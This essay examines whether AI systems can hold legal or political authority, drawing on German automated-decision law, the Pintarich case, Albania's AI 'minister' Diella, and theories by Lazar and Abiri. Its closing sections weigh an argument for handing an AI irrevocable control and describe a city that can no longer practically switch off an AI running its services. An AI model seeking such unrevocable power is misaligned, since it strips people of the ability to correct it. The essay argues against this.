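Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated system to issue an administrative act, which is a binding official decision in a particular case. This is allowed only if another legal provision permits automation for that kind of decision and the decision leaves no discretion or room for judgement. A program might register a car whose papers are in order, but it couldn't decide whether a demonstration was too dangerous to go ahead.

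In German law, an administrative act generally takes effect even if it is mistaken, and remains in effect until an authority or a court cancels it. A decision by such a program therefore changes people's legal positions, even though the program is meant only to work out what the law already requires. The program exercises the power of the public authority that runs it and has none of its own. The legislature used a separate power when it permitted automation.

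The Federal Court of Australia considered a case without such a rule in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer had entered some details into a system that produced letters from a template. The resulting letter to Pintarich stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

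Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it, and that the officer had never made up his mind to waive Pintarich's interest. In their view, nobody had exercised the power to waive it, although the letter looked exactly as it would have if somebody had. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that letting officials disown letters like this one would undermine good administration.

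The majority's view is reasonable for a template letter, because the power belonged to a human who hadn't used it. But under that view, a system that handled every case by itself would never make a decision, so people might have nothing to rely on or challenge in court. Australia's social security legislation avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as the decision of the department's secretary. Like section 35a, this rule determines whose power it is, whether or not the computer has a mind.

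### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's public services website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public tenders and make them free of corruption.

Diella had much less legal authority than its title suggested. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be someone who could be elected to parliament, which rules out software. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Any ministerial power behind Diella was therefore Rama's, and he answers to parliament for it. The public bodies making the purchases kept the power to award contracts.

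When Diella "addressed" parliament that month in a video, opposition members protested that the appointment was unconstitutional. In October Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", meaning assistants for his party's members of parliament. In December anti-corruption prosecutors brought accusations of tender-rigging against the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella, and both were under house arrest.

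Diella could still acquire power without an office. If officials always gave contracts to the bidder it ranked first, its ranking would determine who got the money, and the officials would only sign the contracts. They would still be legally responsible, but they might find it hard to explain decisions they had not really made.

### Can a machine make law?

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and got back a complete bill about replacing stolen water meters. The 35-member council passed it without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, use this case to ask whether an AI system could be the author of a law rather than just help draft it.

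Rabanos and Spaić begin with Raz's idea that an authority claims to be legitimate. When it issues a directive, it claims a right to do so and claims to give people pre-emptive reasons. It must at least be able to issue and communicate directives, and people must be able to tell what the directives are without reopening the argument about what to do. A language model can meet these conditions. But for Raz, a legislator makes law only by expressing an intention to make it, and Rabanos and Spaić conclude that language models have no intentions.

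They distinguish three intentions that might lie behind a law:

1. A type intention is an intention to make a law at all.
2. A token intention is an intention to make a law with this particular content.
3. A causal intention is an intention to change how people behave.

Rosário had the first and third, but ChatGPT produced the wording, so on their account the second was missing. If a system wrote laws without any prompt, all three would be missing. Anyone who thinks that law requires intention would have to say that the system's output was not law, even if judges applied it faithfully.

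Rabanos and Spaić would rather give up the requirement. The Swedish philosopher Karl Olivecrona argued that people respond to a text because it has passed through certain formalities and is labelled "law", not because they detect somebody's will behind it. Francesca Poggi holds that legislators share an intention to follow a procedure and accept its result, but share no intention about what the text means. Rabanos and Spaić add a story about a tribe that finds a book of rules, agrees at a meeting to live by it, and does. One member then discovers that cats produced the text by jumping on typewriters and that somebody collected the parts that made sense. He announces that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong. They also think AI outputs can be law if people use them as law.

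The best reply is that this shows something about texts but not about authority. The book became law because the tribe adopted it, and a second book typed by the cats would bind nobody until the tribe adopted it too. Similarly, it was the councillors of Porto Alegre who exercised a normative power, by voting. They intended to enact the text in front of them, which is a token intention of a sort, even though none of them had chosen the words. Legislators often vote for bills that other people wrote, and some may not have read every page.

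The tribe could go further and resolve that whatever the cats type in future will be law. Each new page would then change people's duties without another meeting. Rabanos and Spaić can say that the tribe has conferred legal authority on the cats, since a legal system's own rules determine who has authority in it. But the cats would not be claiming anything or typing in order to change anyone's duties. It would be more accurate to say that the tribe had bound itself to a process, as people do when they agree to draw lots.

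An AI system that chose rules because of how they would affect people would be less like the cats. Rabanos and Spaić rely on evidence about models from 2023 and 2024, including ChatGPT's statement that it has no intentions. But current models can plan and carry out work that would take a skilled person a day. If an intention is mainly a state that guides plans, as some philosophers think, these models may have intentions. An AI system could then claim authority in Raz's sense, but claiming authority isn't enough to have it, since the impostor with the forged letter also claimed it.

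### Governing without commands

A legislature that wants to stop people from doing something normally has to tell them not to, but software can often prevent the act without giving an order. For example, the boundary Meta put around users' avatars made groping impossible.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, calls this pre-emptive governance. It includes leaving out or removing options that break the rules, and supplying options that comply. It also includes what Karen Yeung calls hypernudging, which means making some options easier and others harder, and adjusting this for each person based on what they do.

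Lazar imagines an online world called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time. Its software makes theft and assault impossible and blocks any message that breaks the designers' rules. There are no commands, and nobody can disobey. Yet we can plainly still ask whether the designers have authority, because they have decided what everyone else can do and say. Authority must therefore be more than a right to be obeyed or to coerce people.

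Lazar concludes that political philosophers should ask about a broader right, the right to govern. To govern is to settle the norms that make an institution or community what it is, put them into practice and, if necessary, enforce them. Since governing doesn't always require obedience, he argues that the right to govern correlates with a duty not to resist or interfere, rather than a duty to obey. This duty concerns the governing power as a whole, so someone can have it and still resist a particular rule.

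Lazar's argument could also apply to his own proposal. If a duty to obey makes sense only where people can disobey, a duty not to interfere makes sense only where they can interfere, and a perfect Pre-Emptopolis might prevent interference too. He could answer that its residents still have bodies in the ordinary world, where they could unplug the servers. The duty not to interfere would then matter mainly outside the system.

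A defender of the older view could also say that the designers of Pre-Emptopolis exercise power that needs a justification, but do not exercise authority. The distinction affects what the residents may do. They would have a duty not to overthrow the designers if the designers had Lazar's right to govern, but could be entitled to hack their way out if the designers had only the kind of justification that an occupying army can have. Establishing a right to govern takes a stronger argument, and Lazar thinks that good results can't provide it.

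### What, how and who

Lazar sets a standard for each of his three questions about power, which are what it is for, how the powerful use it and who they are to use it:

| Question | Standard | What it requires of those who govern |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Substantive justification | They pursue ends that justify the power |
| How? | Procedural legitimacy | They keep to limits that the governed can enforce |
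| Who? | Proper authority | The community they govern has authorised them democratically |

Lazar bases these standards on individual liberty, equality between people, and their ability to shape their shared lives together. If A governs B, C and D wisely but nobody can check or remove A, then B, C and D are at risk from A's next decision. They are also A's inferiors, and they aren't governing themselves.

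The second standard is harder for software to meet than for law. Laws work best when most people follow them without being forced, so governments have to publish them. People can also break them, including publicly as a protest. Lazar calls publicity and resistibility "accidental virtues" of law, because a legal system needs them to work and so they take little deliberate design. Software can control people who don't know the rules and can't break them. Its designers would have to add both properties on purpose, and both might make it less effective.

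Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, shows how the second and third standards differ. Lazar thinks the board's procedures are often impeccable and many of its decisions reasonable. But the board exists because Meta decided to create it, so he denies that it has authority to govern.

Lazar argues that being free to leave a platform is not enough to make staying a sign of consent to its rules. Users also need a reasonable alternative, and another badly governed platform isn't one. Even a decent rival would not help much, because a company that can tell its users to accept its rules or leave is not treating them as equals. A government cannot simply lend a platform its authority either, because many of the platform's users live in other countries and never authorised that government.

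This theory may demand too much of small institutions. A chess website that blocks illegal moves settles and enforces the norms of a community, but hardly anyone thinks it needs an election. Lazar can reply that the stakes are low, since his second and third standards become stricter as power grows in degree, scope and concentration. But he gives no threshold, and many platforms fall between the chess website and the state.

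On Lazar's account, a chatbot also governs its users when it decides what to help them with. Its developer sets the general principles, but the model has to interpret them in each conversation. The principles Lazar wrote about were often secret or unranked. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents that set out whose instructions take priority, which better meet the second standard. They do little to meet the third, because the companies still have the final say over their contents. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It describes what such systems do, which doesn't give them a right to do it.

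### Is goal-shaping a way of governing?

Lazar distinguishes governing from other kinds of influence. A platform that blocks pirated films is governing, because it is putting a norm into practice. It also has power over people when it shows them advertisements, but then it is only trying to sell things.

By this test, the maker of Mara's app did not govern her if it only wanted to keep her watching, or even if it wanted her to run. No norm required her to run, and the app didn't settle anything between her and other people. If the maker instead wanted to stop its users from insulting each other, and chose what each of them saw until they no longer wanted to, it would be implementing a norm of civility by changing what people want. This seems to be governing as much as deleting the insults would be, and it might be harder to notice.

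All three of Lazar's questions would then apply in full. Civility is a reasonable aim, so the maker might pass the first. It would fail the second if it hid what it was doing, and the third if nobody had authorised it. The questions also apply to Mara's original app, since Lazar thinks every relation of power raises them, but the second and third are less strict when power isn't used to govern.

The self-validation problem also arises for Lazar's standards. He treats people's choice not to resist a ruler, when they could easily do so, as a sign of at least minimal endorsement. But if a platform made its users like being governed, few of them would probably object, even if it gave them an easy way to do so.

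### Whether people accept it

The public and philosophers may judge an AI system's right to govern quite differently. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" much as Weber did, to mean a widespread belief that a power is rightful. He cites Beetham for this definition, although Beetham rejected defining legitimacy as a belief.

Abiri's main point is that making an AI system safe and useful won't make people accept its right to govern them. Social media gave many people a much larger audience than they had before, but they still objected to a few companies deciding whose posts others would see. He thinks AI companies could face the same reaction even if their systems were perfectly benevolent.

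He proposes three principles for regulators. Integration means that institutions people already recognise should make the important rules. Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms people in a particular country are used to. Contestation means that people can get an impartial review of decisions that go against them. These principles would probably help, because research on procedures has found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get a fair hearing and an explanation.

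Abiri's principles overlap with Lazar's standards, but a system could meet one set and fail the other. If Albanians came to trust Diella with tenders because they distrusted their politicians, it would have some legitimacy in Abiri's sense but still no legal power to award a contract. Conversely, a parliament could properly vote to give a well-designed system an office, and half the country might refuse to accept its decisions.

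### A task, an office and the last word

In late November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. The company replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

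According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, while Axios stood by its report. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that having an AI system complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from having one govern society.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but a system could govern either by holding an office that people can take back or by having power that nobody can take back.

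Someone who delegates a task still decides what is to be done. A passenger's life depends on the decisions a self-driving car makes, but she chose the destination and the car has no right to choose another. The main question in delegating a task like this is whether the car drives well enough.

Delegating an office to an AI system means letting its decisions bind other people. The German rule on automated decisions does this in a small way, although the decisions legally remain the public authority's. A parliament could go much further, for example by letting an AI system set interest rates. Good forecasts would be a reason to consider this, but the system would have the power only if parliament conferred it by law. Parliament would also have to say who answers for mistakes and provide a way to appeal, and it could later repeal the law.

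Delegating authority is different from giving up the power to take it back. Desai and Riedl point out that in agency law, a principal's control depends on her being able to end the relationship. If she can't, it is hard to see how the agent still works for her. A people that gave a superintelligent system an irrevocable right to rule would be acquiring a ruler rather than delegating authority.

One argument for giving an AI system control permanently is that people might otherwise take it back at the worst possible moment, perhaps because a demagogue had persuaded them to. Constitutions already protect some rights from temporary majorities for similar reasons. But people still interpret those constitutions, and can usually amend or replace them if they turn out badly. If people gave an AI system control permanently and turned out to be wrong about the system, they could not correct the mistake.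 The transfer would also bind people who had never agreed to it. Locke held that a father can't give away his children's freedom by consenting to a government, and it is no clearer how one generation could give away the freedom of all later ones.

People could also lose the final say without deciding to give it up. Suppose an AI system has run a city's traffic lights, ambulances and power supply for thirty years. The council still has the legal right to switch it off, but nobody dares to, because the engineers who knew how to manage without it have retired and the council's advisers expect hundreds of deaths in the first week. To keep this right usable, the council would have to train new engineers and run the services by hand for a few days every year, even though this would badly disrupt traffic.
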